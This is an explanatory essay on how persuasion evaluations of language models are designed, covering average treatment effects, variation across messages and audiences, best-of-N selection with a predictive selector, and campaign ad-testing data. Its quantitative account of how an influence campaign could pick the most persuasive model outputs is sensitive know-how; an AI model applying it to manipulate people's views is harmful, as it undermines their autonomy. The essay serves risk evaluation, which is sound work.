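# Measuring how persuasive language models are at their best, not only on average

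## What a persuasion experiment measures and what varies within it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing and then produces its own text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Governments, companies and academic researchers use experiments called persuasion evaluations to measure how far the models can change people's minds. Some people read a message written by a model or have a conversation with it, and the researchers then compare their opinions with those of similar people whom nobody tried to persuade.

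Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, define persuasion as any deliberate attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a direction chosen beforehand. Their survey covers studies from January 2022 to October 2025 on politics, public health, online shopping, charitable giving and misinformation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* that there was little evidence of anyone maliciously using AI to persuade people at scale, but that this might change as the technology advances.

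The result of an evaluation is usually one number, the average shift in opinion. A model that averages 5 points on a 100-point scale might write messages that all work about equally well, or a few excellent ones among many that do nothing. A campaign that could find the excellent ones would be unlikely to send out a typical one. Whether the average is the right number therefore depends on how it will be used and on what the experiment averaged over.

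### One experiment, step by step

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a persuasion experiment. In April and May 2024, the researchers recruited 25,982 American adults online. They randomly assigned each participant one of ten policy stances, such as that the US should abolish the electoral college, and also randomized what each participant read. Three quarters read a message by one of 24 language models, 5 percent read a message by a human, and 20 percent, the control group, read nothing. Each model had written three messages for each stance, 720 in all, following simple instructions to argue for it persuasively in about 200 words. Every participant then answered four questions about the stance on a scale from 0 to 100.

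The experiment measures persuasion by subtracting the control group's mean answer from the mean answer of those who read a message. Statisticians call this difference the average treatment effect. Answers are on a 0 to 100 scale, and one point is called one percentage point (pp). If the readers average 56 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 6 pp. In this experiment, the estimate for a model of average size was 5.77 pp.

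Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference to the messages. In the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding simulates 500 patients whom a treatment harms by about 0.5 units on average. If a doctor knows how each patient will respond and treats only those who will benefit, the treated patients do 2.17 units better than the untreated ones, and the harmful treatment looks beneficial. If the doctor flips a coin for each patient instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. Letting people choose which political arguments to read creates the same problem as letting the first doctor choose whom to treat, since they may well pick the arguments they are ready to accept.

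Other experiments keep this basic design but change parts of it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) replaced the single message with a conversation of two to ten turns. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement both before and after. A control group was still needed, because a person's answer can change between the two ratings for reasons unrelated to the model. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the similar example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin but might have gone away without it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared the final ratings with those of a control group, and used the earlier ratings only to make the comparison more precise.

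The control condition can differ too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so they also spent time talking to a machine but did not encounter an argument. Compared with this control, conversations with AI models shifted agreement by an average of 13.9 percentage points in the first two studies.

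Studies also use different scales, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a single open conversation of the conventional kind, about a universal basic income. Its effect was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 percent of the distance from one end to the other. The same effect is 0.36 standard deviations, or a change of 21 percentage points in the intended direction if people are sorted only into those for and those against the proposal, as in a vote. Percentage points of agreement and percentage points of the vote are different measures, though both are abbreviated "pp".

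### From one person's change of mind to one number for a model

Behind the subtraction of group means stands a quantity that belongs to a single person and a single message. Let Y(i, m) be the answer that person i would give after reading message m, and Y(i, 0) the answer that the same person would give at the same moment without reading it. Then

effect of message m on person i = Y(i, m) − Y(i, 0).

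A person either reads the message or does not, so researchers see only one of the two answers that person could give. Recruiting more people does not let them observe the difference between the two answers for any one person.

They can still learn the average of the differences, because the average of Y(i, m) − Y(i, 0) over a population equals the average of Y(i, m) minus the average of Y(i, 0). Random assignment lets them estimate each of these averages from a different group of people. This does not carry over to other summaries. As Ding points out in an exercise, the median answer with treatment minus the median answer without it is in general not the median of the individual effects.

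Two rounds of averaging lead from here to the headline. Averaging over people gives the true effect of a message:

true effect of m = average over all people i of [Y(i, m) − Y(i, 0)].

This is the average treatment effect that message m would show in an unlimited sample. Averaging these true effects over the messages that a model writes gives the usual score for the model:

headline effect = average over all messages m of [true effect of m].

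The differences between people disappear in the first average and the differences between messages in the second.

### What varies

The same model, given the same instructions, writes a different message each time, and one message may contain a better argument than another. People differ in what they already believe, what they know and how willing they are to reconsider. Opinions are also firmer on some issues than on others. Models differ too, as do the instructions researchers give them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, telling models to present facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

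Three statistical terms help describe this variation. The standard deviation of a set of values is roughly their typical distance from the mean. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the set lies, so a message at the 90 percent quantile is more persuasive than 90 percent of the others. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation of the estimates researchers would get if they repeated the whole experiment many times with new participants.

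In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of true effects at 0.98 percentage points across models, 2.32 across issues and 3.42 across individual messages. The choice of message may therefore matter more than the choice of model, at least for static text and the 24 models they tested.

Sampling noise is a source of variation of a different kind, because it lies in the measurement and not in the messages or the people. Even if every message had exactly the same true effect, the estimates would differ, since each message happens to reach different readers. The standard error of a difference between two group means is approximately

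√(s²/n₁ + s²/n₀),

where s is the standard deviation of people's answers, n₁ the number of readers and n₀ the size of the control group.

In the single-message experiment, each of the two largest models had around 2,400 readers, but a single message by one of them had only about 80, and a single message by one of the smallest models had about 12. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible on a 0 to 100 scale, the standard error is about 0.6 pp for a large model's average, 3 pp for one of its messages, and 7 pp for one message by a small model. The researchers adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge, which lowers these errors somewhat. An error of 7 pp is larger than the average effect. With so few readers, the message that scores best may be the one whose readers happened to agree with it already. Researchers report averages for models partly because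 an experiment of ordinary size can measure averages well.

### Four messages and four people

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose a model has written four messages on one issue, the whole population is four people, and we have a table of every message's effect on every person, in percentage points. No experiment could produce this table, because we never observe both a person's answer with a message and their answer without it.

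| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Average for the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 14 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Message B | 4 | −2 | −2 | 20 | 5 |
| Message C | 10 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Message D | 8 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Average for the person | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The headline effect is 5 pp. It would also be 5 pp if every cell in the table were 5, but then it wouldn't matter which message was sent or to whom. Here it matters a great deal. Even a positive average for a single message can mislead. Message D averages 1 pp, but it moves only Ann in the intended direction, has no effect on Ben and Cara, and moves Dan in the opposite direction.

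The "persuasive tail" of a model may mean its best messages. The best message in the table is A, with a true effect of 12 pp, more than twice the headline figure. A sender who can identify message A doesn't need to know anything about the audience, because it does well with everybody. An experiment with enough readers per message can in principle find it.

The phrase can also refer to the most movable people. Ann shifts by 9 pp on average, whichever message she reads, so a sender who could not tell good messages from bad ones would still gain by addressing only her. Her average shift describes the audience at least as much as the model, and a different model might move her equally far. In practice researchers cannot identify individuals like Ann, but they can estimate the average treatment effect within groups, such as the supporters of each of two parties. This is called a conditional average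 effect. The overall effect is the average of the group effects, weighted by group size, so an overall effect of 5 pp could mean 9 pp in one half of the population and 1 pp in the other.

Finally, a sender can look for the best pairing of message and person. Dan moves 20 pp when he reads message B, the largest effect in the table. The averages don't reveal this, because message B is exactly average among the messages and Dan is less movable than Ann. To exploit the pairing, a sender has to know something about both Dan and message B. If every person received the message that moves them most, the average effect would be 14.5 pp, compared with 12 pp if everyone received message A. Most of the gain over the headline 5 pp therefore comes from finding one good message, and matching adds another 2.5 pp. With other numbers in the table, matching could easily add more than finding one good message.

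The variance across the sixteen cells, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 50. Differences between the message averages account for 18.5 of this, and differences between the personal averages account for 7.5. The other 24 comes from the pairings, and is the variation left after allowing for how good each message is and how movable each person is. This remainder is large for Dan and message B, whose averages would predict an effect of 6 pp when the actual effect is 20 pp. An experiment that gives each person one message can estimate the part due to messages directly, but it can study the other two parts only through groups of people.

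The rows of the table are harder to define when the treatment is a conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that researchers assign a chatbot and its instructions, but the participant helps to write what follows. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist steers the exchange back towards civility, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange gets steadily worse. No two participants have the same conversation, so a row can only stand for a model together with its instructions, which Fresh and Shin call a policy. Each cell is an average over all the conversations that this policy might have produced with this person, since a model's replies differ from one run to the next.

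Sorting transcripts by how much each participant's opinion changed is not enough to find a model's best conversations. A large change may come from an unusually good argument, or from a participant who was already close to changing their mind and whose own replies led the model to the argument.

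## When the average is enough and when choosing the best output changes the answer

For some purposes the differences between messages and between people do not matter, and the average is all that an evaluator needs. Suppose a chatbot discusses a proposed law with a million people, and nobody picks among its replies. If the conversations shift people by 5 pp on average, the shifts add up to five million points. The total is the same however unevenly the shifts are spread, because the average already includes the strong conversations along with the weak ones. In general,

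total influence = number of people reached × average effect.

The average is the right measure of harm if two conditions hold. First, outputs must reach people without being selected, so that the average over what the model writes is also the average over what people read. Second, harm must add up across people, so that moving ten people by 1 pp is as bad as moving one person by 10 pp. Then knowing how persuasive the best outputs are adds nothing to an estimate of total harm. The average must still cover the people and topics involved in real use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, found that manipulation differed between domains and places, and rejected single scores as uninterpretable.

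Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reason from averages in this way in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, a chatbot raised support for benefits for undocumented immigrants by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.349. They then combined average effects with the cost of getting voters to watch or chat. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, though they judged the ordinary methods much easier to scale. The calculation doesn't need to consider the best conversations separately, because the campaign sends every voter to the same chatbot and doesn't select among its outputs.

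### What the argument for the tail assumes

A campaign can ask a model for a hundred messages, keep the best one and send it to everybody. This is called best-of-N selection. The average over the hundred then mostly describes messages that nobody reads. This argument against relying on the average depends on four assumptions, each open to objection: the campaign can produce many outputs cheaply, their true effects differ, the campaign can tell which are better, and it can reuse the chosen output at scale.

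Text drafts are cheap to produce, but finding out which one works is expensive. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, report from practitioners that testing an advertisement costs about $2.50 per respondent. At that price, testing a hundred messages on a thousand people each costs $250,000, and each video costs about $15,000 more to produce. A small group could not afford this and would need a cheaper way to choose, such as a model trained to predict which messages persuade.

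The hundred drafts may also be near-copies of each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that a language model repeats itself when given the same open-ended request many times. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reported a similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so a user gets less variety by asking one model again than by switching to another.

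*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the original finding. In the best-known example of that finding, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to fall into two clusters. In a reproduction with 15 models, the two-dimensional plot used to display such clusters captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation, and all twelve topics had more than two clusters.

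Both sides compare the content of the answers, but choosing the best output matters only if the answers differ in their effect on readers. Two messages that make the same point may differ in persuasiveness because one contains a striking figure, and two unrelated arguments may be equally persuasive. The spread of true effects in the single-message experiment, 3.42 pp, is more direct evidence, but that experiment included small models whose messages were sometimes incoherent or off topic. Part of the spread may therefore come from those failed messages, and a user choosing among a current model's outputs would find little of that variation to exploit.

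Telling good outputs from bad ones is harder in persuasion than in some other kinds of misuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests on a single attempt, but to 74 percent of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who wants such an answer has a fair chance of recognising it. But the sender of a persuasive message can't recognise it as persuasive just by reading it, because its effect occurs in other people. The sender has to run an experiment or trust a selector whose scores only partly match the true effects.

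Reusing the message that did best in a test can also fail, because it may do worse with a different audience or after the news has changed. Hewitt and colleagues found that the features of successful ads changed from one election to the next. A sender also has to get people's attention before any message can work. And a sender can't reuse a conversation, the format in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that models now out-persuade even professional canvassers and championship debaters. The sender can still reuse the chatbot's instructions, or have a selector choose among possible replies during the conversation.

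These objections mostly concern the size of the gain from selection, and none refutes the argument outright. A short formula can estimate that gain.

### The gain from choosing, in one formula

Let μ be the average true effect of a model's messages, τ (tau) the spread of their true effects, N the number of messages the user generates, and r the accuracy of the selector, meaning the correlation between its scores and the true effects. Then

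expected effect of the chosen message = μ + r × τ × c(N).

Here c(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

To derive the formula, suppose the selector scores all N messages and the user keeps the one with the top score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score is on average c(N) standard deviations above the mean. But part of any high score is luck or error. When scores and true effects correlate at r, a message that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected true effect only r standard deviations above average. The winner's expected advantage is therefore r × c(N) standard deviations of true effect, or r × c(N) × τ percentage points. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme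 Order Statistics* (2020) states the same result in general form and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

If the selector is an experiment, r depends on how noisy the experiment is. For an unbiased test with standard error SE,

r = τ / √(τ² + SE²).

A test whose standard error equals τ thus has an accuracy of 0.71, and one whose standard error is three times τ has an accuracy of 0.32. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) shows mathematically that when companies choose among product ideas by testing them, the true value of the ideas they select rises as the noise in the tests falls.

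The factor c(N) grows very slowly. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated it as 2.25 for 50 draws, 3.04 for 500, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. They recommend abandoning a popular shortcut, the square root of 2 log N, because it is far too high at ordinary sizes (2.80 for 50 draws). A much better approximation is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/N. Going from 100 messages to 10,000 raises c(N) by only about half, so generating more messages does not lead to unlimited persuasion, at least if the bell curve is the right shape.

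### Two worked cases

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on the single-message experiment, gives μ = 5.77 and τ = 3.42 for messages written by language models. Hewitt and colleagues estimate μ = 0.85 and τ = 0.34 for the effect of 2020 US presidential campaign ads on vote choice. The table applies the formula to both pairs of estimates, with 100 messages to choose from. The figures in brackets compare the chosen message with the average one.

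| Selector accuracy (r) | Model-written messages | Campaign ads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 5.77 pp (×1.0) | 0.85 pp (×1.0) |
| 0.3 | 8.3 pp (×1.4) | 1.1 pp (×1.3) |
| 0.5 | 10.1 pp (×1.7) | 1.3 pp (×1.5) |
| 1 (perfect choice) | 14.4 pp (×2.5) | 1.7 pp (×2.0) |

A user who cannot judge the messages at all can expect only an average one, however many the model writes. A perfect selector choosing from a hundred messages would find one two and a half times as persuasive as the average. Improving the selector tends to help more than generating more text. For the model-written messages, raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 1.7 percentage points, while keeping r at 0.3 and generating 10,000 messages instead of 100 adds 1.4.

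A selector with r = 0.3 will hardly ever find the best message. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page on the statistics of extremes, reports simulations in which r has to reach about 0.78 before the top scorer among 10 candidates has an even chance of being truly the best, and about 0.91 among 100. But the user doesn't need the best message, and at r = 0.3 the chosen one is on average 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 77 percent of the others. Any single choice is still uncertain, because a score with r this low narrows the range of likely true effects very little, and about one choice in five would turn out worse than the average message.

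The two columns also show the difference between relative and absolute gains. The absolute gain is r × τ × c(N), and the relative gain is that amount divided by μ. Perfect selection doubles the effect of the campaign ads but adds only 0.85 pp, so a report that selection "doubles persuasion" is hard to interpret without μ. Even the perfectly chosen ad has less than a third of the effect of an average model-written message. Part of this difference comes from what the studies measured, since many people hold firmer views on a presidential election than on the privatization of veterans' healthcare.

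The relative gain matters to someone who has already decided to spend money on persuasion, because it determines how much more the same money buys. Hewitt and colleagues simulated this for US Senate campaigns, assuming that untested advertising costs $200 per vote and that τ is about half of μ. A campaign with $5 million would gain 25,000 votes without testing its ads and another 15,197 if it tested them first. With $1 million, it would gain 5,000 votes without testing and another 1,581 with it. The larger campaign gains more from testing even in proportion to its budget, because it can afford to produce and test more ads and then show the best one to more people.

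The simulation assumes that the spread of effects shrinks at the same rate as the average when ads are aired rather than shown in a survey. If the spread shrank faster, testing would be worth less. At the estimated spread, the best strategy in the simulation was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on tests, but when the spread (τ) was close to zero, it was not to test at all.

Someone who asks whether a model could change public opinion on a dangerous scale needs to know the absolute gain. If the best available message moves people by 1.7 pp, a model that can find it is useful to campaigns in close races but is not a means of mass conversion. At 14.4 pp, the worry would be more serious. The formula uses both μ and τ, so an evaluation that reports only their ratio is as incomplete as one that reports only the average.

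### What the bell curve leaves out

All these figures assume that true effects are normally distributed and linearly related to the selector's scores, and that the messages are independent draws. The shape of the distribution matters because the mean and standard deviation alone do not determine how good the best message is. Suppose that 74 percent of a model's messages have an effect of 7.8 pp and the other 26 percent, which are incoherent or off topic, have none. The mean is still 5.77 and the standard deviation still 3.42, but the best of a hundred messages now moves people by 7.8 pp instead of 14.4. A perfect selector gains only about 2 pp over the average, because all it can do is avoid the failures. This is a serious possibility for the single-message experiment, given its weak models.

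A normal distribution can also underestimate the best message by a wide margin if most messages are about equally good and a very few are far better. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives the largest possible expected maximum for independent draws from one distribution, a result that goes back to 1954. For 100 draws, it is 7.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the normal distribution. With μ = 5.77 and τ = 3.42, perfect selection could in principle give almost 30 pp. Nobody has shown that persuasive messages have such a distribution, and an effect of that size from 200 words of text would be astonishing. But the bound shows how much the 14.4 pp figure depends on assuming a normal distribution.

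Some evidence from another field suggests that the shape of the distribution matters in practice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query among tens of thousands. Forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to transformed risk scores were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a method that used only the ten highest scores. Persuasion may not behave the same way, but calculating a best-of-1,000 effect from a mean and a standard deviation is still extrapolation, and the result becomes less trustworthy as N grows.

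### When harm is not proportional to the shift

The upper tail can matter even if nobody selects anything, because the second condition behind the average may fail. Imagine an attacker who wants one particular official to leak a document, and suppose the official will do so only if their attitude shifts by at least 20 pp. Small shifts in other people can't make up for failing with the official. Two models both have an average effect of 5 pp, but the standard deviation across people and conversations is 5 pp for one and 10 pp for the other. If the effects are normally distributed, the less variable model reaches 20 pp in about one conversation in 740 and the more variable one in about one in 15, so the more variable model succeeds about fifty times as often.

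Evaluations of other harms have found models that score alike on average but differ in their worst cases. *SHARP* (2026) scored language models for social harm, with higher scores being worse. Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet had almost the same mean, 0.46 and 0.45. Claude's mean was slightly better, but its average over the worst 5 percent of cases was worse, at 3.78 compared with 3.50 for Gemini.

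Jones and colleagues argue that extremes deserve attention because a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough. Their examples include instructions for making dangerous chemicals, where one success may be enough. Most political persuasion is different, since changing one person's mind rarely matters much. The argument applies better to persuasion aimed at people with unusual power or access.

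Elections have a threshold too, but it applies to a total. Suppose a proposal passes only if average agreement rises by 8 pp, and a sender uses the model-written messages with μ = 5.77 and τ = 3.42. If each voter reads a newly written message, strong and weak messages average out over a large population, the average shift is very close to 5.77 pp, and the proposal fails. If the sender draws one message at random and sends it to everyone, the average shift is that message's true effect, which exceeds 8 pp about 26 percent of the time. Whether the proposal passes then depends on the upper tail of message effects, even without any selection by the sender.

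Variation helps a sender whose average falls short of the threshold but hurts one whose average is already above it. If the proposal needed a rise of only 4 pp, for example, a single random message would fail about 30 percent of the time, while new messages for every voter would make success almost certain. A sender who can choose well gains in both cases, which is one reason Hewitt and colleagues think that picking an above-average ad could decide a close election.

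### A model with a selector is also a system

Defenders of the average have a good reply to the argument from selection. A language model together with a selector is itself a system. It produces one output at a time, so an experiment can measure its average effect on people in the usual way. On this view, evaluators don't need special statistics about the upper tail. If they worry about users who generate a hundred messages and keep the best, they should build a system that does the same, run the experiment and report the mean.

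For *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot being tested generated at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last study), and the trained model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. Participants saw only that reply. This selection raised the average effect of openly available models by 2.32 percentage points compared with the same models without it. The smallest of these, Llama3.1-8B, went from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

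For the commercial models of the leading companies, the selector added only 0.63 pp on average. In one study it made no detectable difference, and in the other it added 0.80 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, leaving the selector less to choose from, which means a smaller τ. Alternatively, the selector may have been worse at ranking the replies of better models, which would mean a smaller r. Because the gain depends on the product r × τ, the average effect of the combined system does not distinguish between the two explanations.

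Selection could probably achieve larger gains than these. The selector compared only replies written under the same instructions, although the instructions themselves considerably affected persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a selector able to choose across instructions would do better. They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personalization in their data had an effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average combination. This estimate also involves selection, but among chatbot configurations rather than individual replies, and it is still an average effect.

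The dispute is therefore about which system to test. A company that wants to know how its chatbot affects ordinary users should test the chatbot as it is, because those users read whatever reply they get. A government worried about a well-funded influence campaign should test the model with the best selector the campaign could plausibly have. Both would report averages, but neither average could replace the other because they measure different systems.

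Testing every combined system is impractical, however, because there are many possible selectors, some don't exist yet, and each new combination needs its own expensive experiment. An evaluator who knows a model's mean μ and spread τ can at least estimate what a selector of a given accuracy would achieve. The bare model's average is not enough for this estimate, and it can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model X has a mean of 6 pp and a spread of 1 pp, while model Y has a mean of 5 pp and a spread of 3 pp. X is more dangerous if the user sends the first message generated. With a selector of accuracy 0.3, Y overtakes X once the user generates 13 messages, and at 100 messages the expected effects are 6.8 pp for X and 7.3 pp for Y.

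## How far messages truly differ in persuasive effect

The ranking of models X and Y depended on τ, the spread of true effects across messages. Measuring τ is difficult because sampling noise makes the messages' effects look more different than they are. Estimating τ by the standard deviation of the estimated effects would therefore overstate it.

### Separating true spread from noise

Random-effects meta-analysis is the usual way of removing the noise. It treats the estimate for message j as a sum of three parts:

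estimate for j = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ.

Here μ is the average true effect of all the messages, uⱼ is the amount by which the true effect of message j differs from that average, and eⱼ is sampling error. The standard deviation of the uⱼ is τ. Which people happen to read a message has nothing to do with how good the message is, so the two sources of variation are independent and their variances add up:

variance of the estimates = τ² + average SE².

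Researchers can calculate the left side from their results, and the standard errors from the number of readers and the variation in their answers. Subtracting the squared standard error from the left side gives τ². Suppose the estimates for 50 messages have a standard deviation of 1.5 pp and each has a standard error of 1.2 pp. Then τ² is 2.25 − 1.44 = 0.81, and τ is 0.9 pp. If the standard errors had been 1.5 pp, the estimate of τ² would be zero, and the experiment would give no sign that the messages differ.

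With real data, the analysis should give more weight to messages with more readers, because their effects are estimated more precisely. It also has to allow for correlated errors within an experiment, because all the messages usually share one control group. If that group contains unusually hostile people by chance, every message looks better than it is. Hewitt and colleagues checked such a procedure on simulated data in which every ad had the same true effect. Their test falsely detected differences about 5 percent of the time, which is the intended rate.

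### Pulling noisy estimates toward the mean

Once μ and τ are known, they also improve the estimate for each single message. Because part of any high score is luck, the best guess of a message's true effect lies between its own score and the average:

best guess for j = μ + w × (estimate for j − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The weight w is close to 1 when the test is precise and close to 0 when the result is mostly noise. w equals the square of r, the accuracy of an experiment used for selection.

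An estimate shrinks less when messages differ more in their true effects. Take an ad that scores 2.15 pp above average in a test with a standard error of 1 pp. If τ is 1.42, as in the 2018 US elections, w is 0.67 and the ad is probably about 1.4 pp better than average. If τ is 0.34, as in the 2020 presidential race, w is 0.10 and the ad is probably only about 0.2 pp better.

Shrunken estimates are more accurate for single messages, but they understate how much the whole set varies. In the presidential example, the raw estimates would have a standard deviation of 1.06 pp, the true effects 0.34 pp and the shrunken estimates 0.11 pp. The upper tail would therefore look too long in a chart of raw estimates and mostly disappear in a chart of shrunken ones. The shrinkage formula also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so if a few messages are exceptionally persuasive, it shrinks their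 estimates too much.

### Differences among 617 campaign ads

Hewitt and colleagues applied random-effects meta-analysis to the archive of Swayable, a company that tests political advertising. In 2018 and 2020, 51 campaigns used Swayable to run 146 experiments, testing 617 video ads on more than 500,000 respondents. All the ads supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Respondents watched either an ad or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive is complete, so nobody could leave out tests with disappointing results.

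The table gives their estimates for vote choice. "Downballot" races are those for offices below the presidency. The last column is a rough prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect of a new ad 95 percent of the time. It is calculated as μ ± 1.96 × τ, which assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that μ and τ are known exactly.

| Elections | Respondents per ad | μ (pp) | τ (pp), with 95% confidence interval | τ / μ | Range for a new ad (pp) |
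|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.27 | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) | 0.63 | −0.5 to 5.1 |
| 2020 downballot | 348 | 1.18 | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) | 0.40 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| 2020 presidential | 717 | 0.85 | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) | 0.40 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

A campaign with one new ad needs the prediction interval, which is wider than the confidence interval for the mean. For the presidential ads, the confidence interval for μ runs only from 0.69 to 1.00, because hundreds of ads go into estimating the average. In 2018 the prediction interval included negative effects, and about one ad in eighteen lost votes for its sponsor if the effects follow a bell curve.

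Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the ratio of τ to μ averages 0.51 across their analyses, so an ad that is 50 percent better or worse than average is not unusual. The differences are small in absolute terms, and for the 2020 downballot races the evidence that the ads differ at all is borderline, since the confidence interval for τ reaches zero.

Part of the variation could come from the races rather than the ads, because voters may be easier to move in one state than in another. A campaign choosing among its own ads can't exploit such differences. When Hewitt and colleagues compared only ads within the same experiment, τ fell from 1.42 to 1.26 in 2018 and from 0.47 to 0.37 in the 2020 downballot races, and hardly changed for the presidential ads. Most of the variation is therefore between ads that a campaign could choose from. They also reanalysed other researchers' tests of policy ads,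 which had been repeated after six months, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

Other features of the data affect the average effect and the spread differently. In some 2018 surveys respondents could answer "no opinion", and those who had seen no campaign ad chose it more often. Leaving out the people who gave this answer may bias the average effect, but it should shift the estimates for all ads in an experiment by about the same amount, so the differences between ads should change little. The archive also contains only ads that a campaign thought worth producing, so the spread among all the ideas it considered was probably larger. Finished ads are therefore an imperfect guide to a language model's unscreened drafts.

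How much a campaign gains from testing depends directly on τ. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with different numbers of ads and respondents, running 10,000 imaginary experiments for each combination. In each experiment, the campaign aired the ad that scored best and was credited with that ad's true effect, not its test score. At the estimated τ, testing lowers the cost per vote from $200 to about $152 with a $1 million budget and about $124 with a $5 million budget. If τ were as large as μ, the best share of the media budget to spend on tests would rise from 10–13 percent to 13–17 percent. A campaign that believes all ads are about equally good will test too little and win fewer votes than it could.

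Hewitt and colleagues found almost no features that consistently predicted which ads were more persuasive, which suggests that finding the better ads requires testing. They had research assistants code the ads for tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts, production quality and other features that scholars or practitioners consider important. They then looked for features that predicted larger effects in every type of election for which they had data. Across 39 comparisons, the only such feature was pushiness. "Pushier" ads did better in both sets of 2020 races, but only in how favourably people viewed the candidate, not in vote choice. Pushiness was also among the features on which the assistants agreed least.

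Within a single election, the main features together explained between 0 and 32 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice. If the 32 percent figure were reliable, a selector that used these features would have an accuracy of about 0.57 (the square root of 0.32), which would be well worth having. But a campaign could learn the right formula only after the election, and the formula had changed by the next one.

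### Why general rules help so little

Research outside election campaigns has the same difficulty. Hewitt and colleagues compare their results with a review of 30 meta-analyses, which covers 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis examines one choice in writing a persuasive message, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics, whether to mention opposing arguments, or whether to stress what people gain by following the advice or what they lose by ignoring it. For the typical choice, the correlation between using the better form and persuasion averaged only 0.10.

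The form that is more persuasive on average also often does worse in individual studies. The typical 95 percent prediction interval ran from −0.16 to 0.37, and the interval included zero for 28 of the 30 choices. In print, for example, stories persuaded slightly better than other formats on average, with a correlation of 0.055, but the prediction interval went down to −0.127, so a new study could easily find that stories do worse.

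The review also looked for firmer rules that apply in particular circumstances, such as using humour for audiences who care little about the topic, and found few. Of 93 average effects under a single condition, 90 had prediction intervals that included zero, as did 211 of 214 under a combination of two. This doesn't rule out more complicated rules, since half of the 30 choices had too few studies to examine even one condition.

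A correlation of 0.10 is small by the conventions of psychology but sizable compared with the effects of political messages. It means the two forms differ by 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 pp if answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. That is almost as much as the average effect of a model-written message in the 24-model experiment. The true differences are probably smaller, because the typical study was small and small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking. The typical study had 161 participants, while reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 requires about 780.

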